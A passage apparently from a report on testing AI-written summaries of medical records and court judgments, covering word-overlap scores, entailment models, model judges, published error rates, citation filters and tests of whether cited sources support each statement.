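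The confidence interval matters most when the test finds no errors. If a share *p* of all summaries contains an error, the chance that 100 random summaries are all clean is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 3%. A hospital that finds no errors in 100 summaries can claim only that the true rate is probably below 3%. Dividing three by the number of summaries checked gives approximately the same limit, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

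### Why word overlap misses a reversed meaning

Checking claims by hand is slow, so developers often report ROUGE, the word-overlap score. ROUGE barely penalises a missing "not" and can rank a wrong summary above a right one. Suppose a clinician wrote the first line below as the reference.

| Text | Meaning | ROUGE-1 (single words) | ROUGE-2 (word pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "warfarin was not restarted after the bleed" | Reference | 1.00 | 1.00 |
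| "warfarin was restarted after the bleed" | Wrong | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| "doctors kept the patient off warfarin following the haemorrhage" | Right | 0.25 | 0.00 |

ROUGE-1 here is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both lines. The wrong line shares six words with the reference, so it scores 12/13. The correct line shares only "warfarin" and one "the", so it scores 4/16.

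Language models do make this kind of mistake. *FAMESUMM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an online consultation in which a doctor told a patient that pneumoconiosis, a lung disease caused by dust, cannot be detected in its latent period, but the summary said that it can. The models in that study are long out of date, but ROUGE has the same weakness whichever model wrote the summary. ROUGE also compares the summary with a reference summary, not with the patient's record, so repeating the reference's mistakes raises a system's score.

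### Entailment models

An entailment model is a small language model trained on pairs of texts. It takes a premise and a hypothesis and estimates the probability that the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. If the premise is the source and the hypothesis is one claim from the summary, these outcomes correspond roughly to "supported", "contradicted" and "absent". A good model should rate the claim "on warfarin" as contradicted by the source text "warfarin stopped after a bleed".

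In *Faithful by Design*, Robert Williams (2026) used a model to score 1,800 summaries of clinical trial records by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. He counted a sentence as faithful if the model estimated a probability above 0.5 that the record implied it. Giving the summarisers related research abstracts raised the share of faithful sentences by 1.3 percentage points. The gain was statistically significant, but a clinician might not notice it. One person also scored 51 of the original summaries by hand. Their lowest marks were for unsupported claims, averaging 1.55 out of 3. This check was too small to establish how well the model's scores match expert judgment.

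Patient records are often too long for small entailment models, which usually read only a few hundred words at a time, so the software has to cut the record into pieces. If it then keeps only the best score from any piece, the admission list is enough to approve "on warfarin", even though the doctors' later entry conflicts with it. A hospital should ask how the software combines conflicting pieces before relying on the score.

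### Model judges

A model judge is a larger language model that receives a claim and the relevant parts of the source and returns a verdict on the claim. It usually writes reasons too, but these are self-explanations and need their own tests.

VeriFact checks text about hospital patients against their records. It splits the text into sentences or single claims, retrieves related facts from the patient's record and asks a language model whether those facts support each one. Its developers combined several clinicians' labels into an answer key by majority vote and further review. The system's best configuration agreed with that key on about 93% of items, which the developers took to be better than an average clinician.

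Other judges rate the summary as a whole. PDSQI-9 is a nine-item instrument for rating qualities such as accuracy, thoroughness and usefulness. Its developers tested it on summaries of a patient's earlier care elsewhere, which prepare a clinician for the patient's first visit. A model judge using the instrument agreed closely with the physicians' ratings, at about 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Such ratings are useful for comparing products, but the hospital cannot tell from a mark of 4 out of 5 for accuracy whether the summary misspelled a clinic's name or listed a dangerous drug as current after it had been stopped.

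High agreement can also hide poor detection, because most claims are right. Suppose 20 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and a judge catches 15 of them but also flags 29 correct claims. It agrees with the clinicians 96.6% of the time, yet it misses a quarter of the errors, and about two-thirds of its 44 flags are mistaken. A judge that approved every claim would agree 98% of the time. Buyers should therefore ask what share of known errors the judge finds and what share of its flags clinicians confirm.

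A hospital can correct a judge's result by having clinicians check a random sample of flagged claims and another of unflagged ones:

true error rate ≈ *f* × *c* + (1 − *f*) × *m*

Here *f* is the share of claims the judge flags, *c* is the share of flags that clinicians confirm, and *m* is the share of unflagged claims in which they find an error. If the judge flags 10% of claims, clinicians confirm 80% of the flags, and they find errors in 1% of the unflagged claims, the estimated error rate is 8.9%. The hospital should repeat this check if it changes the judge, because two judges can give quite different rates, as they did in the quotation study.

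### Notes from mock consultations

For the largest of these studies, Asgari and colleagues recruited 50 doctors to check 450 notes that GPT-4 had written from transcripts of primary care consultations, mostly mock ones. Two doctors compared every sentence of a note with the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript with the note. A senior clinician resolved their disagreements. The reviewers found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%), and 56 of these reversed a clinically relevant fact. They also found that the notes had wrongly left out 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%).

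These percentages have different denominators, and much of what people say in a consultation does not belong in a note. On average, each note had 0.4 hallucinated sentences and 3.8 omissions. Asgari and colleagues stress that hallucinations were more often major (44%, against 17% of omissions). But omissions were so much more common that the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions (286) as major hallucinations (84).

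The overall rates also combine 18 experiments, most of them with different instructions or processing steps. In one, the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. Those 25 notes contained 54 of the 191 hallucinations, although the extra step sounds like a sensible precaution. Of the two best versions, one made one major hallucination and ten major omissions in 25 notes, and the other made two major hallucinations and no major omissions.

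Asgari and colleagues conclude that their best versions make fewer errors than human authors, who averaged one error and four omissions per note in an earlier study. The comparison is convincing for hallucinations, but for omissions it depends on the version, because one of the two best still left out 3.4 items per note, counting minor ones. In a separate experiment, clinicians wrote notes from the transcripts, with slightly more hallucinations than the model's notes but fewer omissions.

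Results may well be worse in a real clinic. Even with no major omissions in 25 notes, the true rate could still be more than one note in ten. The team revised the system after seeing its errors and tested the revisions on the same consultations, which favours the final versions. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, the company whose product they were improving.

### One hundred emergency visits

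Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, tested two models on real records. They randomly selected 100 of 202,059 eligible visits to a San Francisco emergency department and had both models summarise the clinician's note from each visit. They used separate cases to develop the instructions given to the models. Two emergency medicine residents checked every summary, with a senior physician available to settle disagreements.

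| Share of summaries | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| No error of any kind | 33% | 10% |
| At least one inaccuracy (contradicts the note) | 10% | 36% |
| At least one hallucination (absent from the note) | 42% | 64% |
| At least one relevant omission | 47% | 50% |

With 100 summaries, the 95% interval for GPT-4's 42% runs from about 33% to 52%.

In 15 of these hallucinations, GPT-4 filled in a blank left by software that had removed identifying details from the notes. One of these was the most dangerous error in the study. The model wrote that a patient's vertigo was probably due to a stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine. A hospital using complete records would not have these blanks, but the model might still fill in gaps where a scan is illegible or a field is empty. The next most common hallucination, an appointment with a specialist that nobody had arranged, could easily occur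 with complete records.

A senior physician later graded every GPT-4 error from 0, for no potential harm, to 7, for potential death. The average was 0.57, and only three errors scored 4 or more: the invented stroke, a summary that left out the activation of the emergency stroke team, and another that left out a patient's eye pressure. The low average is reassuring about most errors, but a buyer should also ask how many were serious, because many trivial errors can lower the average without making the worst ones less dangerous.

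In Williams and colleagues' study, omissions scored higher for harm on average than hallucinations (0.67 against 0.42), whereas Asgari and colleagues found the reverse. Different definitions explain part of the difference. Asgari and colleagues counted a reversed fact as a hallucination, while Williams and colleagues counted it as an inaccuracy, the most harmful type of error in their study.

### A summariser inside the hospital's record system

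Both studies used GPT-4 versions from June 2023. More recent evidence comes from an August 2026 preprint on IP Insights, a tool built into Epic's hospital record software. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), researchers collected 706 of the tool's summaries across seven hospitals and built an automated detector that splits a summary into small factual units and checks each one. The detector flagged 11.79% of 40,452 units in 671 summaries, or about seven per summary.

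Yesil Science's conclusion that the tool fabricated nearly one in eight clinical facts is too strong, because the figure counts software flags and clinicians had confirmed the detector's accuracy on only five summaries. The detector agreed with physicians on 96.95% of the 295 units in those summaries and disagreed on nine. At the same rate of disagreement across all the summaries, the true fabrication rate would be about 9% if every disagreement were a false alarm and about 15% if every one were a missed error. Five summaries are too few to rule out a larger correction, but only a very large one would bring the rate near 1%.

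The tool also used, on average, only 5.8% of the available notes. This may be partly deliberate, as Epic's *AI for Clinicians* describes Inpatient Insights, apparently the same product, as analysing "recent patient data". Recent notes would probably include last week's entry stopping a patient's warfarin. They could exclude a bleed from five years ago, which matters just as much to a doctor considering restarting the drug. The hospital therefore needs to know which notes the tool reads.

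When the tool replaced an earlier summary with a new one, the two had the same meaning in only 37.9% of the 385 pairs. Some variation is harmless, and new entries in the record may account for some of it. But if only one of two summaries of the same record mentions a bleed, testing a single summary does not measure what the next clinician will see. Testers should generate several summaries of each case and count the errors in all of them.

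### What users report

Hospitals often rely on feedback from the clinicians who use the tool. This costs much less than an independent check. TechTarget described a Stanford pilot of Gemini 2.5 Pro in which physicians gave feedback on 100 discharge summaries. They reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%, and saw no potential for harm in 88%.

Users can report only the errors they notice, so these figures are probably too low, especially for omissions. Users' impressions of time saved may also be unreliable. In the same pilot, more than 65% of the clinicians thought the tool saved them time, and nearly a third put the saving at over 15 minutes per summary. But the measured average saving was 2.9 minutes, which was not statistically significant.

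The amount of editing is no better as a measure. *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that in a New York pilot covering 100 admissions, junior doctors changed a smaller share of the AI-written summaries than of the physician-written ones, yet senior physicians found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts. Low editing rates that a vendor presents as proof of accuracy may instead reflect how readily busy doctors accept the text.

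Descriptions such as "high accuracy" also need supporting numbers. *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* uses that phrase for GPT-4o's summaries of patients' charts, although clinicians had to correct errors in 40% of cases and found the summary not thorough enough in 45%. Healthwatch England's findings on NHS scribes show buyers which errors to look for, but not how often they happen.

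### Why the published rates differ so much

An error rate looks better per sentence than per summary. If 1.5% of sentences are wrong and errors are independent, a 30-sentence summary has a 0.985³⁰, or about 64%, chance of containing no errors. About 36% of such summaries therefore contain at least one error.

The notes in the study of mock consultations averaged 29 sentences. If errors were spread independently across sentences, the study's rate of 1.47% per sentence would mean that about 35% of notes contained at least one hallucination, which is close to the 42% of emergency summaries that did. Real errors tend to cluster in difficult cases or bad versions of a system, which would lower the 35% somewhat. Even so, most of the apparent gap between the two studies arises because one counts sentences and the other counts whole summaries.

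| Study | System | Source | Who checked | Result and unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | GPT-4, June 2023 version | Mostly mock consultations | Two doctors per note | Hallucinations in 1.47% of note sentences; 3.45% of transcript sentences omitted |
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-4, June 2023 version | One emergency note per patient | Two residents per summary | Hallucinations in 42% of summaries; omissions in 47% |
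| Preprint described by Yesil Science | Epic's IP Insights, studied in 2026 | Hospital records | Software | 11.79% of factual units flagged |
| Stanford pilot described by TechTarget | Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model | Hospital stays | Physicians using the tool | Hallucinations in 2% of summaries; omissions in 25% |
| Breast surgery study | GPT-4o, a 2024 model | Charts in PDF form | Clinicians using the tool | Errors to correct in 40% of cases |

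A buyer should ask for the number of errors per summary, with major errors listed separately, because a clinician acts on the whole summary. Developers also need the error rate per claim, since a longer summary has more chances to be wrong. A system can lower its errors per summary by writing less, so the number of omissions must be reported alongside that figure.

### Comparison with physicians' own summaries

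Studies that compare summarisers with physicians disagree. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024), clinicians rated physician-written emergency department handover notes higher than the model's. The physicians' notes averaged 4.90 out of 5 for correctness and the model's averaged 4.52. For patient safety, the averages were 4.50 and 4.06.

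In a newer comparison, researchers at Stony Brook University had reviewers assess discharge summaries for 60 complex hospital stays of 7 to 21 days. The reviewers preferred the AI version for 95% of the stays and found fewer omissions in it, according to UA.News' *Doctors chose AI discharge summaries in 95% of cases*. Both kinds of summary contained errors, and the researchers found no significant difference in how harmful these were likely to be.

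Newer models may explain some of the change, and the difference in task may also explain some of it. A doctor handing over one emergency patient remembers that patient well, but nobody remembers every entry from a three-week stay. A model has the greatest advantage when the human author also has to work from a long record. Reviewers find summaries of long records the hardest to check, so their preference for the AI version is weaker evidence than a full comparison with the source.

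### Omissions, long records, patient groups and updates

Failure to catch omissions is the most serious weakness in current testing. Omissions were more common than hallucinations in most of the studies that counted both, and automated checks that start from the summary's claims cannot find them. Human reviewers also disagree more about omissions than about inaccuracies. In the San Francisco study, initial agreement was 91.9% for omissions and 95.8% for inaccuracies. A hospital can reduce the disagreement by deciding in advance which facts no summary may leave out. For a patient with a recent bleed, these would include every drug that affects clotting, whether the patient still takes it, and who may restart it.

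The problem grows with the length of the record. The emergency notes had a median of about 800 words, and Williams and colleagues excluded admitted patients and any notes too long for the older model to process at once. CU Anschutz's *Evaluating AI in Clinical Summarization* reports that one patient in five arrives with a chart of around 200,000 words. Results from the shorter notes are weak evidence of how accurately a model would summarize such a chart, in which several entries may contradict one another. Testers who cannot read all of it can start with the full medication history and the specialist letters, then search for conflicting entries on the facts that matter most. They should report how much of the source they read, because an omission count from a partial reading is a minimum.

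Few studies can show whether a summariser works equally well for everyone. A review of 30 studies cited in *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* found that 87% used only English-language text, two tested their system on data from elsewhere, and one analysed risks to patient safety. Small random samples do not solve this problem. The San Francisco sample included only 11 Latinx patients, so even if none of their summaries had contained a certain kind of error, the true rate for such patients could still have been as high as 24%. Hospitals should include more patients from smaller groups, and more consultations through interpreters, then report each group's rate with its own interval. Rickman's method of changing one detail of a patient's record can reveal differences with fewer cases.

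Any of these results may no longer hold once the vendor changes the product. GPT-4 made fewer errors than its predecessor on the same emergency notes, but a new model or instruction can also make results worse, as adding a fact-extraction step did for the mock consultations. A speaker quoted in TechTarget's coverage of Epic's AI tools expected to spend more development time on auditing, tracking and evaluating the tools than on building them.

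Hospitals can keep a fixed set of difficult cases, with the expected facts written down, and run the summariser on them after every change to the model, its instructions or the documents it can read. A second set of recent cases, drawn at random each time, guards against a vendor tuning the product to the fixed set. The contract should require the vendor to announce changes before they take effect. Otherwise, the hospital may not discover that its summariser has started leaving out stopped medicines until a patient is harmed.

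## Measuring errors in legal summaries

A hospital can check most statements in a summary against the patient's record. A lawyer checking a summary of a judgment also has to ask who made each statement and whether the court accepted it. A judgment usually sets out both sides' arguments before the court's own view, so a summary can copy its words exactly and still be wrong if it presents one side's argument as the court's view.

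### Kinds of error

The examples in this table are invented.

| Error | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| A party's argument becomes the court's finding | "The ministry submits that the arrest warrant is forged." | "The arrest warrant is forged." |
| A condition or exception disappears | "The ministry must disclose the file unless this would endanger a witness." | "The ministry must disclose the file." |
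| A remark in passing becomes the reason for the decision | "The appeal is out of time and fails. We add that the medical report seemed careful." | "The appeal turned on the medical report." |
| The outcome is wrong | "We set aside the refusal and order a new hearing." | "The court granted asylum." |
| A citation is invented | The judgment cites no case on late evidence. | "The court applied a 2014 ruling on late evidence." |
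| A citation is misplaced | "The ministry relies on a 2014 ruling, which does not help us." | "The court followed the 2014 ruling." |
| A dissent disappears | Two judges dismiss the appeal and a third would allow it. | "The judges dismissed the appeal." |
| A later correction disappears | Answer 15: "No, never detained." Answer 90: "The police kept me for two nights." | "Denies detention." |

In common-law systems such as those of England and India, the reason for a decision can bind later courts, but a remark in passing cannot. A lawyer who trusts a summary that confuses the two may cite a rule that the court never laid down.

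Claim-by-claim checking can miss a party's allegation stated as fact, because a sentence such as "the arrest warrant is forged" matches a line of the judgment almost word for word. The checker has to record who made each claim and whether the court accepted it. *Nyay-Darpan* (2025), a system for Indian consumer cases, includes a yes/no check, recommended by legal experts, of whether the summary's list of issues keeps the two parties' claims separate. A summary might still pass that check even if it attributes one claim to the wrong party.

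Some statements in a summary are only partly right. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) gives the example of a summary that mentions a $10 million life insurance policy. The witness's testimony supported the amount but not the type of policy.

Lawyers can also grade how serious an error is. In *Place Matters* (2025), two qualified lawyers checked models' descriptions of the law at a given reference. They called an error minor if the description was still accurate in most essential respects, and major otherwise. That scale can understate the seriousness of a missing exception. A summary that drops "unless this would endanger a witness" is accurate in most respects, but wrong on the only point that matters to an applicant whose witness is in danger. Graders should therefore ask what the reader would do differently if the error were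 corrected.

### Lawyers and word-overlap scores disagree

Shukla, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2022), in *Legal Case Document Summarization*, asked two recent law graduates and a senior law academic to rate 35 summaries from 0 to 5. Seven methods had each summarised the same five Indian Supreme Court judgments. The methods are long out of date, but comparing the experts' ratings with automatic scores is still useful. The table gives the six methods with published scores on the same collection of judgments. ROUGE-L is a version of the word-overlap score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

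| Method | How it works | ROUGE-L | Experts' overall rating | Experts' rating for covering the final ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal-Pegasus | Rewrites | 0.341 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| BART-MCS | Rewrites | 0.330 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Gist | Copies sentences | 0.308 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| CaseSummarizer | Copies sentences | 0.279 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| SummaRuNNer | Copies sentences | 0.274 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| DSDR | Copies sentences | 0.270 | 3.9 | 4.2 |

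The method that experts rated highest had the lowest ROUGE-L score, and the two they rated lowest had the highest scores. The automatic scores cover 100 judgments but the expert ratings cover only five, so the exact order could change with more cases.

The reference summaries explain part of the disagreement. They were headnotes, short official-style summaries published with the judgments, and the law graduates and their professor were not very satisfied with them. The rewriting methods were trained on thousands of these headnotes, so a high score showed that a method had learned to imitate them.

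Word overlap also gives little weight to the outcome, because courts can state it briefly. In the UK Supreme Court's press summaries, which Shukla and colleagues used as a second set of references, the ruling takes up about 5% of the text, so a summary that omits it loses little of its score. The experts noticed that several methods did well on the early parts of a judgment but got worse from the middle onwards, and the ruling normally comes at the end.

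Shukla and colleagues also correlated the experts' overall ratings with each automatic score. The average correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.21, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They calculated each correlation from only five summaries, so these values are rough. The experts' ratings correlated at 0.53 with one another, so part of the disagreement was between lawyers.

A model judge may do better. In *BriefMe* (2025), a benchmark built on the written arguments that American lawyers file with courts, an author with legal training reviewed 30 summaries that a model judge had scored below 3 out of 5 and 75 that it had scored 4 or 5. The high-scoring summaries were clearly better, although the difference between a 4 and a 5 was sometimes arbitrary. Some of the low-scoring ones would have been acceptable if they had not added information that was wrong or absent from the source. Such a judge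 could help a buyer discard poor products, but it is little help in choosing between good ones.

### Expert ratings in English and Hindi

Most people in India do not know English well, though most of the country's legal texts are written in it. *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization* (Datta, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) tested whether extra training on Indian legal texts improves summaries in English and Hindi. A law graduate with two years' experience rated 40 summaries of ten judgments on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written each one.

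| What the expert rated | English, without extra legal training | English, with it | Hindi, without | Hindi, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important information | 3.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Consistency with the judgment | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Parties' arguments | 2.0 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Statutes and earlier cases | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Reason for the decision | 3.3 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
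| Final ruling | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The English summaries covered the ruling well even without the extra training, but they were weak on the parties' arguments. The row for arguments is the most relevant one for a court that wants a pre-reading note. The improvement is fairly consistent in English but less certain in Hindi, because a difference of 0.3 amounts to three points across ten summaries, and a second lawyer might have scored them differently.

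The errors included a "Supreme Court of Bombay", which does not exist. A Hindi summary attributed to the Supreme Court a statement that was not in the judgment. Naming the wrong court can mislead a lawyer about whether lower courts must follow the statement.

Datta and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4 struggles with this task, but they rely on automatic scores for 50 judgments, and no lawyer rated its summaries. In Hindi, GPT-4 scored 7.1 out of 100 for shared word pairs, against 26.7 for the best specially trained model. That model had learned from more than 2,000 summaries in the same collection, while GPT-4 had received only a one-line instruction, so the gap may reflect differences in wording more than mistakes.

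One of the automatic scores came from SummaC, which uses an entailment model. Shukla and colleagues had rejected SummaC four years earlier because it gave expert-written summaries average scores of only 0.49 for Indian judgments and 0.37 for British ones. A buyer who sees such a score should ask what a good human summary would get.

### Controlling invented citations

Software can search the original document for each citation in a summary, so invented citations are easier to catch than most legal errors. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) used the model DeepSeek V3 to turn 328,605 Italian tax judgments into structured records. Each record covers one legal question and includes the facts, the court's reasoning, the sources it cited and why, the outcome and a short summary. Processing the whole collection cost about $1,150.

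A filter then compares every citation in a record with the judgment:

1. It looks for the same text, ignoring spaces and punctuation.
2. If that fails, it converts the citations in both texts to standard identifiers and compares those.
3. If that fails too, it looks for the citation's number with its year within 100 characters.
4. It removes the citation if none of these steps finds a match.

General legal principles, such as proportionality, have no number or year. The filter keeps a principle only if it appears both in the judgment and on a list of 182 recognised principles.

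Two experts with doctorates in tax law checked the results for 50 judgments. Of the 264 citations the model produced, 31 (11.7%) were invented. The filter removed 29 of these and seven valid ones, leaving two invented citations among 228 (0.9%, 95% interval 0 to 2.3%). In both, the number and year matched something in the judgment, but the model had named the wrong court. Twenty of the 31 invented citations were to supposed principles, some of which were ordinary legal concepts that the model had mislabelled. Excluding citations to principles, 4.7% were invented before filtering.

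A real citation can still be irrelevant or wrongly explained. The experts considered only about 73% of the remaining citations relevant to the legal question in the record. They judged that about 81% of the model's explanations of why the court had cited a source were correct. If a record contains two such explanations and errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.81², or about 34%. So a product advertised as free of invented citations could still often mislead its users.

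The filter also accepts citations that only a party had relied on, because they appear in the judgment. Piccioli and colleagues note that Italian tax judgments often report the parties' citations without adopting them. Developers could search only the court's reasoning, but they would first have to find it reliably. The headings vary so much that the software located them in only some of the judgments. Hou, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence*, found that about 10% of the case documents they analysed had errors in the standard phrases that separate sections.

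Omissions were again more common than inventions. The model identified 78 legal questions, and an expert could not find four of them in the judgments. It found 70% of the questions that one expert listed and 82% of those that the other listed. The instructions asked for the main questions, "typically one or two", so some of the omissions followed from the instructions. The experts also differed, with one listing 47 questions and the other 37 for the 20 judgments that both read.

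The written summaries nevertheless averaged 4.85 out of 5 for completeness. The experts rated completeness separately for each question the model had found, so missed questions could not lower the score. A buyer should check whether a completeness rating covers the whole judgment.

### Copying, rewriting or both

Deroy, Ghosh and Ghosh (2026), in *A Tree-of-Thoughts Inspired Hybrid Approach for Legal Case Judgement Summarization using LLMs*, tried to combine copying with rewriting. The model extracts sentences on the facts, issues, ruling and reasoning, scores them for completeness and accuracy, and then writes a summary from them.

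They tested this on 50 Indian judgments with two models. With DeepSeek-R1, the mixed method scored 0.306 for shared word pairs, copying 0.295 and rewriting 0.249. With Llama-3.2, the mixed method scored 0.239, copying 0.224 and rewriting 0.230. Law graduates had written the reference summaries by extracting sentences, which favours methods that keep the original wording. On BERTScore, which compares meaning more than wording, DeepSeek-R1's rewritten summaries scored about the same as its mixed ones (0.598 and 0.596).

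No lawyer rated the results, so the study does not show which method makes fewer legal errors. The design has no category for the parties' arguments or for dissents, so the first step may discard both. The published instruction for the second step supplies only the extracts, so the model cannot check whether they are complete unless it still has access to the judgment.

### Machine and staff summaries at a regulator

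The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services, ran one of the few direct comparisons between AI summaries and those written by government staff. According to interest.co.nz, ASIC hired Amazon Web Services to run the trial between 15 January and 16 February 2024, using public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance* reports that Meta's Llama2-70B produced the AI summaries and ten staff members wrote the human ones.

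Five other assessors from ASIC scored the summaries without being told that a machine had written some of them. The staff summaries received 61 of 75 points and the machine's received 35, according to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024). For coherence, the machine scored 10 out of 15 and the staff 12, but iStart's *GenAI summarising may lead to more work* gives the machine only 5 for identifying recommendations on conflicts of interest. The machine was also poor at finding references to ASIC in a long document. ASIC's chair told a Senate committee that the output was bland but not misleading, whereas Amazon's draft report described incorrect information in some summaries.

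The trial's results are a poor guide to current models, because the model it tested is several generations old and the team spent only one week adjusting it. Its design is worth copying, with two changes. The two kinds of summary should have the same layout and length, because three of the five assessors said afterwards that they had suspected a machine was involved. The assessors should also count specific errors, since a total out of 75 does not show whether the machine left out a recommendation or wrote dull prose.

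### What the tests leave out

Researchers test legal summaries on published judgments in place of the files that courts and officials use. Hou and colleagues attribute the shortage of legal documents partly to courts' fear of leaking confidential data. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) found no public collection of legal summaries with human ratings, so the study used 30 patents. A judgment is easier to summarise than a case file because the judge has already chosen the relevant facts, resolved the conflicts and announced a result. The judgment, or commentary on it, may also have been in the model's training data. Error rates measured on judgments are therefore likely to be lower than they would be for confidential files.

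The groups of raters are small, and they come from few legal systems.

| Study | Documents | Legal raters |
|---|---|---|
| Shukla and colleagues | 5 Indian judgments | 3 |
| Datta and colleagues | 10 Indian judgments | 1 |
| Piccioli and colleagues | 50 Italian tax judgments | 2, who both read 20 of them |
| *BriefMe* | American legal briefs | 1 |
| Deroy and colleagues | 50 Indian judgments | None |

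The three Indian studies in the table also share an author, Saptarshi Ghosh. In another Indian study, *Augmented Question-guided Retrieval (AQgR) of Indian Case Law* (2025), law scholars and students rated each field in structured summaries of 50 judgments. Shukla and colleagues collected 793 UK Supreme Court judgments, but their experts rated only summaries of Indian judgments.

Very little of this work covers interviews, witness statements or sets of documents that contradict one another. Farzi and colleagues built a prototype for transcripts of depositions, the sworn testimony that American lawyers take before a trial. A model lists the facts in the transcript with their page and line numbers, then marks each as present, partly present or missing in the summary. The prototype uses nine public transcripts of about 3,760 lines each, and they report no tests with lawyers. If the model misses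 a correction when listing the facts, the check will not show that the summary omits it.

For a court, the lack of tests on conflicting documents matters most. A pre-reading note summarises a bundle before anyone has made findings, so nearly every important statement in it is one party's claim. A court could build its own test from closed cases. One lawyer for each side would list the points the note must contain, and the court would count how many appear and how many are attributed to the right party.

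A government office should worry more about not knowing how errors affect decisions. It can measure its error rate because it holds the transcripts, but that rate alone does not show how many people received the wrong decision. For example, the Home Office removed 9% of the summaries from a British asylum pilot, but the harm they would have done depends on how officials would have used them.

To test whether an error in a summary changes decisions, an office could take closed cases and prepare two summaries of each, identical except that one contains an error. Different officials would then decide the case from each version, with their usual access to the file. If officials grant 50% of claims with the correct summary, the office would need about 390 decisions on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40%. That is far more than any of these studies collected, but a large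 asylum authority makes that many decisions in its ordinary work.

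## Testing whether the explanation is faithful

Error rates show how often summaries depart from their sources, but they do not cover the links and reasons beside the summary. Anyone testing a source link has three questions to answer:

1. Does the linked passage exist in the source?
2. Does the passage support the statement?
3. Did the statement depend on the passage?

Ordinary software can check that a cited passage exists, and a clinician, a lawyer or an entailment model can assess whether it supports the statement in the summary. It is harder to test whether the statement depended on the passage, because the tester has to change the passage in the source and run the system again to see whether the statement changes.

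Wallat and colleagues also require that a faithful citation stay the same when someone adds irrelevant documents, as long as the answer does not change.

### Citation precision and recall

Two percentages cover existence and support:

citation precision = links whose passage supports the statement ÷ all links

citation recall = statements that their links support ÷ all statements

Suppose a summary contains 50 statements. The system gives 40 of them one good link each and the other ten no link. Precision is 100% and recall is 80%, so a vendor who quotes only precision hides the missing links.

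Trivial links can inflate both percentages. Wallat and colleagues describe an answer about a novel in which a character spends three months in a coma. The model cited documents for the book's title, which was already in the question, but not for the three months. A clinical summary could likewise score well if it links the patient's name and date of birth but not the medicines. A hospital should therefore calculate both percentages separately for the statements that decisions depend on.

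### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Two other measures address dependence. They come from ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of language software, and *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) applies them to legal texts. Adapted to summaries, they are:

comprehensiveness = P(*y* | *D*) − P(*y* | *D* without *r*)

sufficiency = P(*y* | *D*) − P(*y* | *r* alone)

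Here *D* is the source, *y* is the statement, *r* is all the text that the statement's links point to, and P is the probability the model gives the statement. Comprehensiveness is high if removing the linked text makes the statement much less likely. Sufficiency is close to zero if the linked text alone makes the statement about as likely as the whole source does, so a low sufficiency score is good. Comprehensiveness resembles the leave-one-out score, but it removes all the linked text at once and does not use logarithms.

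The invented figures below are for the statement "on warfarin", with a link to the admission medicines list.

| | Full record | Without the list | List alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model relied on the list | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Model guessed from the heart condition | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

Comprehensiveness distinguishes the two models, but sufficiency does not, because a model given only the admission list will probably repeat it. Neither measure shows that the statement is false.

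### Deletion, edit and cue tests

A tester who cannot see the model's probabilities can instead count how often a statement appears in repeated summaries. These tests need copies of records, kept separate from the live system, and several summaries of the unchanged record for comparison.

A deletion test works as follows:

1. Choose a statement and find its linked passage.
2. Remove that passage and every other passage that gives the same fact.
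3. Generate several new summaries.
4. Compare how often the statement appears before and after the removal.

If "warfarin stopped after a bleed" appears in nine of ten summaries of the full record and in eight of ten after some text is deleted from the record, the statement hardly depended on that text.

An edit test changes the fact instead of removing it:

1. Choose a fact that appears in both the summary and the source.
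2. Change it everywhere in the copy. In the warfarin record, "stopped" becomes "continued" in the doctors' entry, the medicines chart and any letters, and the instruction to restart only after review has to go.
3. Generate several new summaries.
4. Record whether each one follows the edit, repeats the original fact or does neither.

If the summary still reads "warfarin stopped after a bleed" after the record is changed, that statement reflects what usually happens rather than what is in the record. In the detention interview, the tester could change the first answer from "no" to "yes". If "denies detention" then disappears, the statement depended on that answer.

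A cue test examines the model's stated reasons:

1. Add a detail that ought not to matter, such as a note on the cover of an asylum file that a colleague expects a refusal.
2. Generate summaries with and without the note.
3. Where the note changed the summary, ask the model why it chose that content.
4. Count how often its reasons mention the note.

Only the summaries that changed belong in this count. If the note had no influence, a self-explanation that leaves it out is correct.

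### Fifty claims through all three questions

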